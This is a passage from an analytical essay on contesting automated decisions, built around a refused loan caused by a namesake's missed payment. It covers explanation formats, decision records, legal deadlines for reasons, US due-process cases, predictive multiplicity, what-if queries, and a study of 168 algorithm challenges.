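In a preliminary study, Yurrita and colleagues asked 58 people what they would contest about a refused home loan. Of these, 28 named the factors or their weights, and 10 named the use of AI itself. A letter that lists only facts about the applicant gives people little help in contesting either. It also needs a sentence on why the lender counts each factor and one on what the software did.

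Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, in *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes and asked them about a system for detecting illegal holiday rentals. The participants wanted help making sense of a decision, support in contesting it, and clarity about who was responsible. A refusal letter could meet part of this need by giving the name and phone number of someone who can open the recipient's file.

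### One refusal in three versions

The lender could truthfully describe the same refusal in several ways. A letter that uses stock phrases might read, "We could not approve your loan. The main reasons were your payment history and your level of debt in relation to your income."

A letter that explains the decision in figures might read, "Your score was 0.2, and we approve scores above 0.405. Compared with our average applicant, your income raised your score by 0.2, your debt ratio lowered it by 0.3, and your missed payments lowered it by 0.8."

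The third version names the record: "We refused your loan because the credit bureau lists an €85 payment to Halden Furniture as missed in March. Without that entry, we would have approved you. If this account is not yours, tell us and we will ask Halden Furniture whose it is. We also used your income of €50,000 and your debt ratio of 40%."

| Can the applicant... | Stock phrases | Figures | Named record |
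|---|---|---|---|
| spot the error? | Only by guessing | Only if she is certain she has never missed a payment | Yes, because she never had an account there |
| name a ground? | No | Perhaps "I have missed no payments" | "This account isn't mine" |
| say what evidence would help? | No | No, since she doesn't know which payment to ask about | The customer's date of birth in Halden's records |

The letter with figures contains the most information about the model but might still mislead her. If she once paid a phone bill late, she will probably assume the lender means that bill. The third letter contains no score or threshold, yet it is the only one that reliably leads her to the namesake's payment.

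Naming the record intrudes on another woman's privacy, because the applicant learns that someone with her name owes money to a furniture shop. The lender can limit the intrusion by giving only the creditor, the amount and the month. The reviewer can compare the dates of birth without showing the applicant the other woman's.

The form of an explanation matters less than whether the person affected can understand and use it, and no single form suits everyone. In the preliminary study by Yurrita and colleagues, people compared five types and chose the ones that would best help someone contest a refusal. A list of each factor's influence, combined with counterfactuals, received the most choices (29%), compared with 21% for the list alone and 17% for counterfactuals alone. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), a study with loan applications,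 counterfactuals generally lowered people's understanding of what was on the screen. Twelve participants found rule-based explanations useful and easy to follow, and twelve complained that the rules came without reasoning.

Numbers the applicant can check, such as her income, are worth including. A score of 0.2 means nothing to her, so it belongs on a later page.

### What a shorter letter leaves out

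Any shorter explanation leaves something out, and the lender chooses what. The third letter omits the approval threshold, which is fine for this applicant but would be a problem for an applicant whose file is accurate and who thinks the lender is too strict.

When a refusal has several independent grounds, a letter that explains only one is easier to read but would be no use to about half of the people affected. Arunkumar V found that when an explanation fully covered one ground, changing the facts it cited could have reversed the refusal in 49% of these cases, compared with 75% when it covered two or more.

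Attempts to make letters more helpful can also leave out the grounds for a challenge. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) finds that standard methods often highlight factors that consumers can't change, or whose change wouldn't get them the loan. It treats this as a harm, which is right for recourse. But Huang and Grote point out that the factors a decision-maker isn't allowed to use, such as race or gender, tend to be hard to change. If a woman's sex counted against her and the lender leaves it out because she can't change it, the letter omits a fact she could use in court.

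Huang and Grote also borrow the term "explanation hacking" for the practice of decision-makers picking whichever true explanation serves them best. American lenders could do this because they usually give no more than four reasons. Critics cited in *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023) find the lenders' notices rarely actionable or consumer-friendly.

To help an applicant contest a decision, a lender might list on the first page of its explanation every damaging entry that came from someone other than her, however small its effect on the score. This seems better than listing a fixed number of factors, because she knows what she wrote on the application form but may never have seen what a creditor reported about her. Most people have few such entries, so the list would usually be short. The lender should also state how many facts the model used, so she knows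 that the first page doesn't include them all.

### Layers, dialogue and access

Readers want different amounts of detail. Of the 134 participants who saw explanations in the main experiment by Yurrita and colleagues, 51 asked for more about the process or the system, while 23 thought that more information could make the explanation harder to understand. A letter in layers can serve both groups:

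- The first page gives the decision, the damaging entries with their sources, and a way to object.
- The second lists every input with its value and where it came from.
- A third, for an adviser or an ombudsman, gives the formula, the threshold and the model version.

A lender might put awkward information on page two. People have trouble finding information even when they can question a researcher, so the lender should assume that many applicants will read only the first page.

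A chat assistant is useful for explaining what a debt ratio is, but it's a poor substitute for the first page, because the applicant would have to know to ask which creditor reported the missed payment. The assistant should take its answers from the stored record of the decision.

Some applicants can't read the letter in its usual form. The GDPR requires clear and plain language in an easily accessible form, and allows a controller to explain things orally if the person asks. Since June 2025, the European Accessibility Act has required information about consumer banking services to be no harder than level B2, the upper-intermediate level on Europe's scale for language learners. Many adults read less well than that. Screen-reading software can't read a bar chart saved as a picture, and some colour-blind readers can't tell good factors from bad ones in a chart that separates them only by red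 and green.

Naming the record also helps here. "Halden Furniture, €85, March" is still clear after a poor translation, and a relative can read it out over the phone. A phrase like "delinquent obligations" is hard to understand even in the original language.

### Whether lay people can interpret explanations at all

Thomas Grote and Norbert Paulo (2025) doubt that these explanations will help much. As Huang and Grote summarise their argument, interpreting an explanation of an algorithm correctly takes both statistical literacy and knowledge of the field, and institutions can't assume that lay people have either. Lay people are therefore unlikely to understand the logic of a decision well enough to make real use of it.

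This seems right about attributions and about any challenge to the model itself. An applicant who suspects that the lender's weights are unfair to people with short credit histories can't show it from her letter. Huang and Grote reply that counterfactuals are much less demanding, because children learn to reason about how the past might have gone differently sometime between the ages of five and twelve. But understanding the sentence isn't enough, as Behm's case shows. The objection is also weak when the applicant is challenging a false record, because she knows better than anyone which shops she has used.

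The other reply is that she doesn't have to interpret the explanation alone. Huang and Grote's definition of contestability allows for expert help. In *Understanding contestability on the margins*, Karusala, Upadhyay and colleagues (2024) studied public services in India and the United States and found significant barriers to contesting decisions, which lawyers and non-profit staff already help people deal with. They call this help "accompaniment", a term from global health, and suggest that AI systems in public services could take on more of the work of telling people what they need to know.

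People who help others challenge decisions also need explanations designed for them. In *Humans-in-the-Contestability-Loop*, Schmude, Pahr and colleagues (2026) worked with social counsellors, who advise people on welfare, to design a screen for understanding and contesting the output of a system that detects welfare fraud. The counsellors prioritised procedural information and tools for exploring the model's predictions. They also wanted short, simple explanations, written with attention to how a client might feel on reading them. A client frightened by an accusation of fraud may not reply.

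A union or an advice service can also compare many letters, which no individual can do. If one employer's software rejects 40 union members for promotion and nearly all of them work part-time, the union has reason to investigate, even if each letter looks reasonable on its own. This requires that the letters contain enough detail to compare and that members are allowed to share them.

Advice services have limited time, and an applicant who believes her letter has no reason to visit one. An adviser could work through the formula on page three, but couldn't tell from the file that she never bought anything from Halden Furniture. She has to notice that herself when she reads the first page of the letter.

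## When the explanation must be made and delivered

A letter that names the Halden Furniture entry helps the applicant only if that entry led the lender to refuse her and she receives the letter while she can still object. The lender therefore has two deadlines, one for settling its grounds for the decision and one for delivering them, and it can meet either and miss the other. For example, it could answer her complaint within the hour, but with an explanation it has just computed from a newer model than the one used to refuse her.

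### Explaining a different model

Suppose the lender refuses her in April and retrains its model in June on newer repayment records. Debts now count for more and missed payments for much less:

z = 0.1 + 0.04 × income − 4.5 × debt ratio − 0.1 × missed payments

In July she asks for an explanation, and an employee runs her values through the current model. Her score is 0.1 + 2.0 − 1.8 − 0.1 = 0.2, the same as in April, so nothing looks wrong. But the explanation has changed. Without the missed payment, the new model puts her at 57%, which is still a refusal, while an average debt ratio of 0.30 would take her to 66%. The lender would tell her that the missed payment made no difference, although in April she would have got the loan without it. Courts distrust reasons that an authority produces after its decision, and they would be right to distrust this one, even though the lender is being honest.

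The data and the lender's threshold can change too. If Halden Furniture corrects its records in May, rerunning the original model with fresh data gives her 73%, and the lender may not see the problem she is complaining about. To reproduce a LIME explanation exactly, the lender also needs the number that started the random sequence.

Language models are harder to rerun because providers update and retire them, and because the answer may depend on documents the system looked up that day. A lender that uses one should keep the full text of the instructions, the documents and the answer, because it may not be able to reproduce them later.

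### What the lender has to store

To rerun the April decision, someone needs:

- the three input values, with the source and date of each
- the version of the model, including its weights
- the settings, such as the baseline for an attribution or the instructions to a language model
- the threshold of 0.60
- the output, a score of 0.2 and a probability of 55%
- whatever employees entered, changed or approved, and when

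These items make up a decision record. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, treat it as one part of a larger set of records. They base their approach on English administrative law, in which courts mostly ask whether an authority decided properly, not whether it reached the right result. They divide automated decision-making into commissioning the system, building the model, making decisions, and investigating them afterwards. Each stage needs its own records, from the reasons for buying the system to the results of audits.

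For each individual decision, they would have organisations log the inputs and outputs, versions and times, anything unusual, what the system showed its users, and how the organisation told the person. They stress that organisations must record what actually happens, since daily practice tends to drift from written procedure. The lender's manual might require an employee to compare dates of birth whenever a credit bureau entry decides a case, but a copy of the manual is no evidence that anyone did so in April.

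Cobbe and colleagues also argue that a reviewer can often assess a decision without understanding the model, by looking at which factors the developers selected, which data went in and what people did with the output. That is enough for our applicant, but someone whose file is accurate and who thinks the model gives missed payments too much weight would need records from the model's development, which show what data the developers used and how they tested the model.

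### Ten questions for a decision record

Reviewers under that framework generally gather information from several stages. *Record Sufficiency* instead asks for a single record, which the decider makes when it issues the decision. With only that record and the items it cites, a reader should be able to explain the result, know its limits, work it out again and challenge it. The paper derives ten questions from these four uses. For the refused loan, the answers could be:

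| Question | Answer in the lender's record |
|---|---|
| Who claimed what? | The applicant claimed that she qualifies for the loan. |
| Why was the matter still open? | Nobody knows whether she will repay, and nobody has confirmed the bureau's entry with her. |
| What material did the decider use? | Income of €50,000 (payslips), a debt ratio of 0.40 (application and bureau), one missed payment of €85 to Halden Furniture in March (bureau). |
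| Who or what decided? | The April version of the scoring model. No employee opened the file. |
| Which rule applied, and how? | The lender approves above 60%. Her score of 0.2 gives 55%. |
| What is the result, and where and for how long does it hold? | A refusal, for this application only. |
| What does the result not establish? | That she missed the payment, or that other lenders should refuse her. |
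| What must stay true for the result to hold? | The missed payment is hers, and the other values are correct. |
| Can someone repeat the decision? | Yes, from the formula and the three values. |
| On what grounds, and where, can someone challenge it? | Wrong data, a wrong calculation or a forbidden factor. The reviews team accepts requests for 30 days. |

An ordinary system log would contain much of the material, including the rule and the result. The question about what must stay true may help her most, because whoever designs the lender's records has to write down that the refusal depends on the payment being hers, and may notice that nobody checks this. The paper proposes such records for matters that a mechanical rule doesn't settle. Whose payment it was is one of those matters, though the lender could object that its formula settles everything.

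Complete records can still be worthless. In one paper's test of a file format for these records, the format accepted a record in which all 19 answer fields were blank. Stricter checks caught the blank record, but no check could catch a test record in which a dissenting vote had been rewritten as agreement. Real records have similar faults. One online platform had filled the required field for the facts of its decision with "VIDE", French for "empty". The paper also cites a survey of 100 practitioners, some of whom described colleagues falsifying records.

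One of the paper's checks flags any record created more than 24 hours after the decision. It relies on the times in the record, which a lender could alter. Joshua Kroll and colleagues suggested a stronger safeguard, called a cryptographic commitment, in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017). The lender's software would calculate a short code from the record and some random digits, and print the code in the refusal letter. Any later change to the record would produce a different code, and the random digits would stop outsiders from guessing the contents. An ombudsman could then confirm that the record dates from April, but not that it was accurate.

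### Deadlines for delivering reasons

CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* requires American lenders to notify an applicant of their decision within 30 days of receiving her completed application. The notice can give the reasons or just tell her that she may ask for them. If she has to ask, she has 60 days to do so and the lender has 30 days to answer, so the reasons can arrive as late as 120 days after the lender receives the completed application.

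The newest of Europe's several deadlines is in the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive. It protects people who work through apps, such as couriers and drivers. Member states had to put it into national law by 2 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2831* (2024). If a country has missed that date, a courier generally can't rely on the directive against a private platform.

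| Law | When the reasons are due | Can they come after the time to appeal? |
|---|---|---|
| US credit notices | Within 30 days of a completed application, or within 30 days of a request if the notice only mentions the right to ask | **Yes**, if the lender's own review period is short |
| GDPR access requests | Within one month of the request, or up to three months if it is complex | **Yes**, if the appeal period is shorter than that |
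| Digital Services Act | By the day the restriction on a post or account starts | Rarely. All but small platforms must accept complaints for at least six months after informing the user |
| Platform Work Directive | In writing by the day the decision takes effect, for serious decisions such as suspending an account. Otherwise without undue delay | Rarely for serious decisions, **possibly** for others |
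| AI Act, Article 86 | No deadline | **Yes** |

Even if the applicant requests an explanation on the day she is refused, it may come too late for the lender's 30-day review period. If the lender takes the full month that the GDPR allows, it will answer just as the period ends, and if it extends the time by two months, it will answer long afterwards. The applicant should ask for a review immediately and add her grounds later. She could also argue that the lender can't impose a short deadline because the GDPR sets no time limit for contesting a solely automated decision, but she might need a court to agree.

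The Digital Services Act handles this better by starting the period for complaining to a platform on the day the platform informs the user, so a late statement of reasons doesn't shorten it. Lenders and public authorities could likewise start the appeal period when the reasons arrive.

Article 86 of the AI Act, in the AI Act Service Desk's text, sets no time limit for giving an explanation. Even BEUC asks for a fixed deadline only when a deployer refuses to explain, but a deployer that agrees and then takes four months can do as much damage as one that refuses.

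### How long the logs last

A right to an explanation is also of little use once the deployer has deleted the evidence. Under the AI Act, high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). Deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws, particularly on data protection, provide otherwise (European Commission, *Article 26*). Banks and other regulated financial institutions keep these logs with the documentation that financial services law requires.

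Six months is short, because an applicant who asks in the seventh month may find that only the refusal letter survives. CK's dispute over her phone contract lasted more than five years. For 25 months after notifying a consumer, American lenders must keep the application, the information they used to assess it and any statement of reasons. The AI Act's logs may also omit important facts, because a system can record its own events without recording why an employee overrode it.

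Neither of these duties applies yet to systems for credit, jobs or benefits, because the European Union postponed both to 2 December 2027. Until then, the Act may require a deployer to give someone an explanation under Article 86 without requiring it to keep the logs it would need. The GDPR partly fills this gap by requiring controllers to be able to show that they handled personal data lawfully.

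### Canada's decision notes

Canada has started sending many immigration applicants the reasons for a refusal with the refusal itself. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *Explaining application refusals* (2025) says that since 29 July 2025 the department has included officers' decision notes with refusals of most temporary applications, such as those for visitor visas and study and work permits. It extended the practice to most applications for permanent residence on 26 May 2026. The officer who made the final decision writes the note.

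This fixes a serious timing problem. Refusal letters used to be mostly standard phrases, and applicants who wanted the officer's notes usually had to request them under the access to information law, which gives the government 30 days to reply. But someone challenging a decision made in Canada has only 15 days to apply to the Federal Court, or 60 days if the decision was made abroad, so many people had to decide whether to go to court before they knew the officer's reasons.

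The department doesn't send officers' notes for electronic travel authorisations, temporary resident permits or applications on humanitarian and compassionate grounds, and it may remove sensitive passages from the notes it does send. It also uses software to sort some applications before an officer decides, and the officer's notes don't have to mention what the software did.

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada tells people who go to court to state that they have not received the reasons for the decision, even if they have the note. This is sensible because it allows the court to request the complete reasons and check whether the department removed anything from the note.

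### Reasons before the harm

Even reasons given with a decision can come too late if the decision takes away the money someone lives on. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court considered New York City's practice of giving welfare recipients seven days' notice, with reasons, before stopping their payments. Recipients could object in writing, but could get a hearing only after the payments stopped. The Court held that constitutional due process required a hearing first, because someone wrongly cut off might lose "the very means by which to live" while waiting. The recipient had to be able to speak in person and question adverse witnesses, and the official had to state the reasons for the decision and the evidence behind it.

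Six years later, *Mathews v. Eldridge* limited this rule. A state agency had concluded that George Eldridge was no longer disabled. It wrote to him with its tentative conclusion and its reasons, and he replied in writing, but his payments stopped before he could have a hearing. The Court upheld the procedure after weighing three factors:

1. how much the person stands to lose
2. how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake, and how much an extra safeguard would help
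3. what the safeguard would cost the government, including in administrative work

The Court reasoned that disability benefits, unlike welfare, don't depend on poverty, and that decisions about them rest largely on doctors' reports, which people can answer in writing. Justice Brennan dissented, pointing out that after the payments stopped, the Eldridges had lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession.

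*Goldberg* and *Mathews* both support giving reasons before a benefit ends. In *Mathews*, Eldridge had the agency's reasons, and a chance to answer them, before his payments stopped. The cases differ over whether the recipient must also get a hearing by then. Lawyers often treat *Mathews* as a retreat from *Goldberg*, which is accurate only for the hearing requirement.

A state agency might pay a woman $900 a month in means-tested benefits. Its software flags her benefits for termination because payroll records show wages under her name, but someone else with the same name earned them. She stands to lose her rent money, as in *Goldberg*. The risk of a mistake is high if the software matches people by name, and a notice that identifies the employer would let her spot the error at once.

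The agency would have a weak argument if it compared payroll data to the standard, impartial medical reports in *Mathews*, because doctors had reported on Eldridge himself, while nobody has checked that these wages are hers. It could argue more persuasively that courts applying *Mathews* weigh the risk of error across cases in general, so a match that is right 99 times in 100 needs few extra safeguards. But one faulty matching rule can affect everybody with a common name, and a single hearing might expose it for all of them.

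*Goldberg* bars an agency from cutting off welfare first and explaining later, even when the total loss would be smaller. If the software flags 1,000 people and 100 of them are still entitled to the money, ten days' notice means paying about $270,000 to people who aren't entitled, some of which the agency will never recover. Cutting everyone off immediately would withhold only $30,000 from the 100 who are. The rule is still right, because losing $300 could get a poor family evicted, while the agency can absorb its loss.

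Refusing a loan doesn't take away money the applicant already had, and due process binds public authorities but not private lenders, so giving her the reasons with the refusal is usually early enough. However, asking her to confirm her records before the decision, as Huang and Grote suggest, would have avoided the refusal.

### The costs of speed and storage

Software makes short deadlines easy to meet, but writing specific letters is harder. Even the example records that came with the file format in *Record Sufficiency* gave identical instructions for challenging decisions in five different fields, from labelling data to clinical trials, because the author had generated them from a template.

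The lender could send its grounds immediately and take longer to answer a challenge. The Platform Work Directive gives platforms two weeks to answer a worker who asks for a review. That is probably enough time to ask Halden Furniture for a date of birth, but it may not be enough to investigate a claim that the model treats a whole group unfairly. With a strict deadline for such claims, lenders could just send stock replies sooner.

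Cobbe and colleagues warn that recording everything can take vast amounts of space and leave reviewers with too much material they can't use. The refused loan needs only a few lines of data, so privacy is a stronger objection there than space. The record reveals the applicant's income and debts and her namesake's missed payment. Cobbe and colleagues point out that leaks of such records could harm vulnerable people, and that police and people running surveillance programmes might want the records. They recommend encryption, limits on access and a log of everyone who opens a record.

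The GDPR forbids controllers from keeping personal data in identifiable form for longer than they need it. Deleting a record early protects the applicant's privacy but may destroy her best evidence. A lender could reasonably keep the record until the deadline for suing has passed, and longer if she has already complained, while deleting details that could not matter to any challenge. It could also send her a copy of the inputs and the result with the refusal, so that she still has the Halden Furniture entry after the lender deletes its copy.

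## What evidence can overturn a decision, and how challenges fare

Once the applicant knows about the Halden Furniture entry, she still has to persuade the lender to reverse its decision. Some evidence should be enough by the lender's own standards, but other evidence only suggests that the model makes mistakes, as nearly every model does.

### When a decision is wrong

Freiesleben and colleagues call a refusal normatively contestable if the applicant would in fact have repaid, and epistemically contestable if her true values warranted an approval. The decision that her true values warrant is

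d(x) = 1 (approve) if p(x) > τ, and 0 (refuse) otherwise

Here x stands for her true values, p(x) is the actual probability that someone with those values repays, and τ is the lender's threshold of 0.60. The lender can only estimate p(x).

A decision can be wrong in only one of these ways. Suppose our applicant's true values warrant an approval, but she would have lost her job next year and defaulted. Refusing her is epistemically wrong, although the lender avoids a loss by luck. Someone else may have a true probability of 55% and be certain that he would have repaid, but he can't prove it because he never got the loan. So in practice, people mostly have to argue on epistemic grounds.

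Both definitions hold the lender to its own standards. Freiesleben and colleagues chose them because most disputes end in negotiation rather than in court, and a lender should find it hard to reject its own rules. But the definitions don't help someone who thinks the threshold is too strict, or who objects to an accurate model because it uses her sex. She also needs an ethical or legal argument.

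### What an explanation can prove

People often judge a model's explanation by rules of thumb. Freiesleben and colleagues consider three: similar people should get the same decision, a higher income shouldn't hurt an applicant, and certain facts are enough to justify a loan. A counterfactual, a LIME explanation or an anchor can show that a model breaks such a rule. But Freiesleben and colleagues prove that even when the rule is correct, this shows only that the model errs somewhere near the applicant's case, so its decision about her may still be right.

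Suppose a counterfactual explanation shows that the lender refused one person but would approve another who is almost identical. If the two deserve the same decision, one of the decisions must be wrong, but it could be either the refusal or the approval.

A simplified version of their counterexample shows how this can happen. A lender requires an estimated repayment probability of 0.50. Its model has one input, x, which equals the true probability, but the model wrongly doubles x when x is below 0.50. An applicant with x = 0.20 gets an estimate of 0.40, and the lender refuses him. At x = 0.26, he would have got 0.52 and the loan. The refusal is correct, because his true probability of repayment is 20%. He might call it absurd that such a small difference decided the matter, and he would be right that the model is faulty, but its mistake is approving people at 26%.

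A conflict between a LIME explanation and a sound rule proves even less. If the explanation has higher income lowering someone's chances, and it fits the model closely enough, then some of the model's estimates for similar cases must be wrong, but they may not be wrong by enough to change any decision. An anchor that contradicts a sound rule does show that some decision in a similar case is wrong, provided enough people meet the conditions of both.

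Freiesleben and colleagues also give examples from data on German borrowers. In one, a model rejected an applicant who asked for 1,344 marks but would have approved a request for 1,382. The model was a deliberately overcomplicated decision tree with an accuracy of 68%, so odd results like this are not surprising.

These results are correct, but they cover only explanations combined with general rules of thumb, not with what a person knows about herself. The explanation "Without the recorded missed payment, we would have approved your loan" becomes decisive once our applicant proves that the payment isn't hers. An error somewhere nearby can still be a good reason for a review, which is all that Huang and Grote require of evidence for a challenge.

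Huang and Grote find other problems that a counterfactual can miss. An employer's model might reject a woman who isn't white, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept her if she were a white man. Someone who tests race and sex separately would miss the discrimination. Five forbidden yes-or-no factors give 31 combinations to test, and each further factor roughly doubles the number.

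A model that is accurate in general can also be wrong about an unusual person. In another of their examples, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan and vegans often get too little iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. The counterfactual "if you were not vegan, we would not have predicted a high risk" helps him only if he knows enough medicine to see why the usual pattern doesn't apply.

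### A wrong input

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that three kinds of evidence can justify reversing a decision, and the clearest is evidence that an input was wrong. The applicant has to show that the values on file are wrong and that the lender's model would have approved her with the correct ones. Halden Furniture's record of its customer's date of birth proves that the payment isn't hers. Without that payment, the model gives 73%, above the 60% needed for approval.

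The argument depends on the model making correct decisions when its inputs are correct. The lender can hardly dispute that without admitting that it relies on a model it doesn't trust.

An error isn't enough to overturn a decision if correcting it wouldn't change the outcome. If the lender had recorded her income as 50,000 euros when it was 52,000, and the missed payment really were hers, the correction would raise her probability only from 55% to 57%. She could insist that the lender correct its file, but she couldn't insist on getting the loan.

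### Equally good models that disagree

Some of the choices developers make when they fit a model are arbitrary, such as the random number that starts the process. Different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but give different predictions for the same person. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity.

Take a second applicant, whose file is accurate and whom the lender has refused. Suppose the lender trains ten equally good models by the same process, and four of them approve him. Freiesleben and colleagues would estimate a lower bound on how often this process gets him wrong by taking the smaller of the two shares:

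min(4/10, 6/10) = 0.4

The process produces a model that refuses the applicant about six times in ten and one that approves him about four times in ten. It is therefore wrong about 60% of the time if he should be approved and about 40% of the time if he should be refused, so its error rate for him is at least about 40%.

This assumes that his inputs are correct and that the lender's own model is a random product of the same process as the others, with no good reason to think it better. The lender must also draw the comparison models at random and without regard to his case, or it could pick ones that agree with its decision. Because ten models is a small sample, four approvals mean that the true share of approving models could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 74%.

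Freiesleben and colleagues think that other models' disagreement with the lender's decision to refuse him the loan can be sufficient grounds for reversing it. I would give that disagreement less weight, because the 0.4 is not the probability that this particular refusal is wrong.

If refusal is the correct decision, the four models that approve him are wrong and he has no case. In any case, six of the ten models refuse him.

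If a lender approved everyone whom a few equally good models would approve, it would also be lowering its approval threshold without admitting it. Only refused applicants have a reason to complain, so people who were approved, but whom equally good models would have refused, would keep their approvals.

Still, reversing a refusal in a close case costs the lender little. Suppose the ten models put the applicant's chance of repaying at 58% on average, and a default costs the lender one and a half times what a repaid loan earns. The expected loss from approving him is 0.42 × 1.5 − 0.58 = 0.05, or 5% of the profit on a repaid loan, and he may lose far more if he is refused.

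It also matters how far apart the models' estimates are. If they run from 57% to 63%, his case is close, and every threshold produces close cases. If they run from 30% to 85%, the lender knows very little about him, and an employee should ask for more information before refusing. Disagreement between models is therefore a good reason to review a decision, but on its own it is weak grounds for reversing one. A lender could avoid much of the problem by averaging the estimates of several models for every applicant.

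### Facts the model never saw

The remaining ground is a relevant fact that the model doesn't use, which Freiesleben and colleagues call overruling evidence. Suppose the second applicant has paid his rent on time for ten years. Among people with his income, debts and payment record, 55 in 100 repay, but the figure rises to 66 in 100 among those who also have such a rent history. Counting his rent makes the refusal wrong, even though it was right given the model's three inputs.

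Freiesleben and colleagues support this with a theorem that if a lender makes the best possible predictions, using more information never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. As they state it, the theorem holds only for an approval threshold of 0.50. Suppose 65 of every 100 people in a group repay, and the lender approves them all, so 35 decisions are wrong. Rent records then divide the group into halves with repayment rates of 59% and 71%. At a threshold of 0.60, the lender now refuses the first half, and on average 44 decisions in 100 are wrong. The lender still earns more because it avoids costly defaults. Extra information can't increase the expected cost of the errors, weighted as the threshold implies.

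The theorem also assumes that the lender has the extra fact about everyone. In a dispute, the applicant chooses what to submit, and someone who often paid his rent late won't mention it. The lender could reduce this problem by asking every applicant near the threshold for the same document.

Lenders rarely have figures like the 66 in 100. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that without them, the applicant must explain why his evidence should change the result, and the two sides will probably have to negotiate. They think a lender should be most willing to listen when its model predicts poorly or is very uncertain about the applicant.

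### What-if queries

Someone has to run the model again to prove that a corrected input would change the decision. A what-if query lets the affected person do this by changing the inputs and seeing the result. Our applicant would set her missed payments to zero and see 73%. Unlike with an ordinary counterfactual explanation, she chooses what to change, so the lender can't steer her towards advice about earning more.

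Freiesleben and colleagues want people to have this access for a limited set of relevant inputs. They argue that the GDPR may already support it, since an explanation could include any evidence that helps someone understand the decision. Their argument is reasonable, but the Court of Justice has only suggested that a controller could describe the effect of a change in the data. It hasn't required controllers to let people choose the change.

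Huang and Grote also propose giving people a limited number of queries, but worry that people won't know which to make. Kyle Behm, the job applicant with bipolar disorder, might not have realised that his condition was relevant to a personality test. Huang and Grote suggest that case workers who know the law, the field and the model could help, much as a doctor asks a patient the right questions about a headache. People could test their most plausible suspicions first or spread their queries over different kinds of factors.

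*Beyond Explanation*, by the independent researcher Matthew Stewart, makes the most detailed proposal. A person would request access within 30 days of an adverse decision and could make up to 50 queries on the version of the model that made the decision. Each query would return a score, a measure of its uncertainty and a ranking against other people. If the organisation no longer had that version, the presumption would favour the person.

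In Stewart's main example, an employer's software gives Maria, a 58-year-old engineer, a score of 0.42 when she needs 0.60. Changing her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 raises the score to 0.71. Maria could then appeal, and the employer would have to justify the difference. Replacing the names of older technologies with newer ones also raises her score, to 0.69, but this is much weaker evidence because an employer may need the newer skills. Stewart accepts that people will disagree about which changes should be irrelevant and leaves the question to whoever hears the appeal.

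### Gaming, copying and privacy

One objection is that people will use the queries to learn how to cheat. For the refused loan this risk is small, because learning that missed payments count doesn't let anyone remove a real one from a credit bureau's file. The risk is greater when the model reads text that applicants write themselves. Stewart replies that civil rights groups in the United States have tested landlords since 1968 by sending pairs of similar applicants, without the gaming that people feared. The comparison is imperfect because those testers don't want to rent the flat. For fraud detection, where cheating is the main worry, he would give access only to licensed representatives.

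Organisations could also cheat by running a fairer model whenever they detect a test. Stewart compares this to emissions fraud by carmakers and recommends unannounced audits and penalties.

Companies also fear that competitors will copy their models. Stewart calculates that 50 queries would reveal very little about a model with many inputs. But a single applicant could reconstruct a formula as short as the one for the refused loan with four queries, unless the lender rounded the results. Stewart also suggests a limit of ten queries a month across all of a person's applications, but then 50 queries would take five months, longer than many appeal periods.

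Privacy is harder to protect. Huang and Grote warn that someone might use a model's answers to infer sensitive information, and that the known safeguards work only for a small number of queries. But fewer queries mean less chance of finding the error, so Huang and Grote would set the limit according to what is at stake.

Freiesleben and colleagues concede that training several models, answering queries and reading extra evidence would be a costly burden for a lender. They reply that the right to contest means little without such evidence, and that an organisation that can't support challenges perhaps shouldn't automate the decision. The number of challenges may also be manageable. Stewart estimates that Americans file about 8 million disputes a year over their credit files, or one for every 25 people who use credit.

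### What happened in 168 cases

Stewart divides the ways in which a challenge can fail into five types:

- The person doesn't know why the organisation decided as it did.
- She has an explanation but no evidence with which to check it.
- She has evidence but nowhere to take it.
- An appeal body exists but has no clear standards.
- She wins, and the organisation doesn't correct anything.

He then collected 168 legal and regulatory cases about algorithms from 2012 to 2025, mostly American, and recorded whether the challengers obtained evidence about the system. He counted a case as a success if it led to a judgment, an injunction, a regulator's finding or a settlement of at least $50,000.

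| Access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 |

Challenges succeeded in 101 of the 109 resolved cases with access to evidence and in 1 of the 11 without it. That one success came in California, where the state reversed mass lockouts from unemployment benefits after a public outcry. Among the cases with evidence, the quality of the organisation's explanation made almost no difference to the outcome. All four challengers who received detailed explanations but no evidence lost.

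Stewart gives several reasons why this contrast doesn't show that access to evidence causes success. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove. Challengers who obtain the evidence and find nothing wrong may drop the case, and defendants who expect damaging disclosures often settle. Challengers with strong cases may also be more likely both to obtain the evidence and to win.

Another weakness is that Stewart coded the cases alone. When he recoded 50 of them two weeks later, he gave the same answer about access in 47, which shows that he was consistent but not that another coder would agree. His published list of cases also gives slightly different totals of 94 successes in 101 cases with access and 1 in 14 without.

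More seriously, his measures of access and success are not always independent. He classed borderline cases as partial access if the challengers could make specific, testable claims, which is easier for people with strong cases. He also listed CK's dispute with Dun & Bradstreet as a success with full access, although she went to court because the company had withheld the information. Some of the successes, such as a $25 million settlement over hidden fees at the delivery company Grubhub, have little to do with contesting an automated decision.

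All six challenges that failed despite full access were lawsuits against online platforms. Stewart attributes the failures to Section 230, an American law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post, and concludes that evidence doesn't help when the law rules out the claim. The conclusion is sound, but these cases support it poorly. Courts dismissed the suits before the plaintiffs could demand internal documents, so it is doubtful that the plaintiffs had full access. The Supreme Court also decided one of the cases, *Twitter v. Taamneh*, under an anti-terrorism law rather than Section 230.

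### Eric Loomis and the Houston teachers

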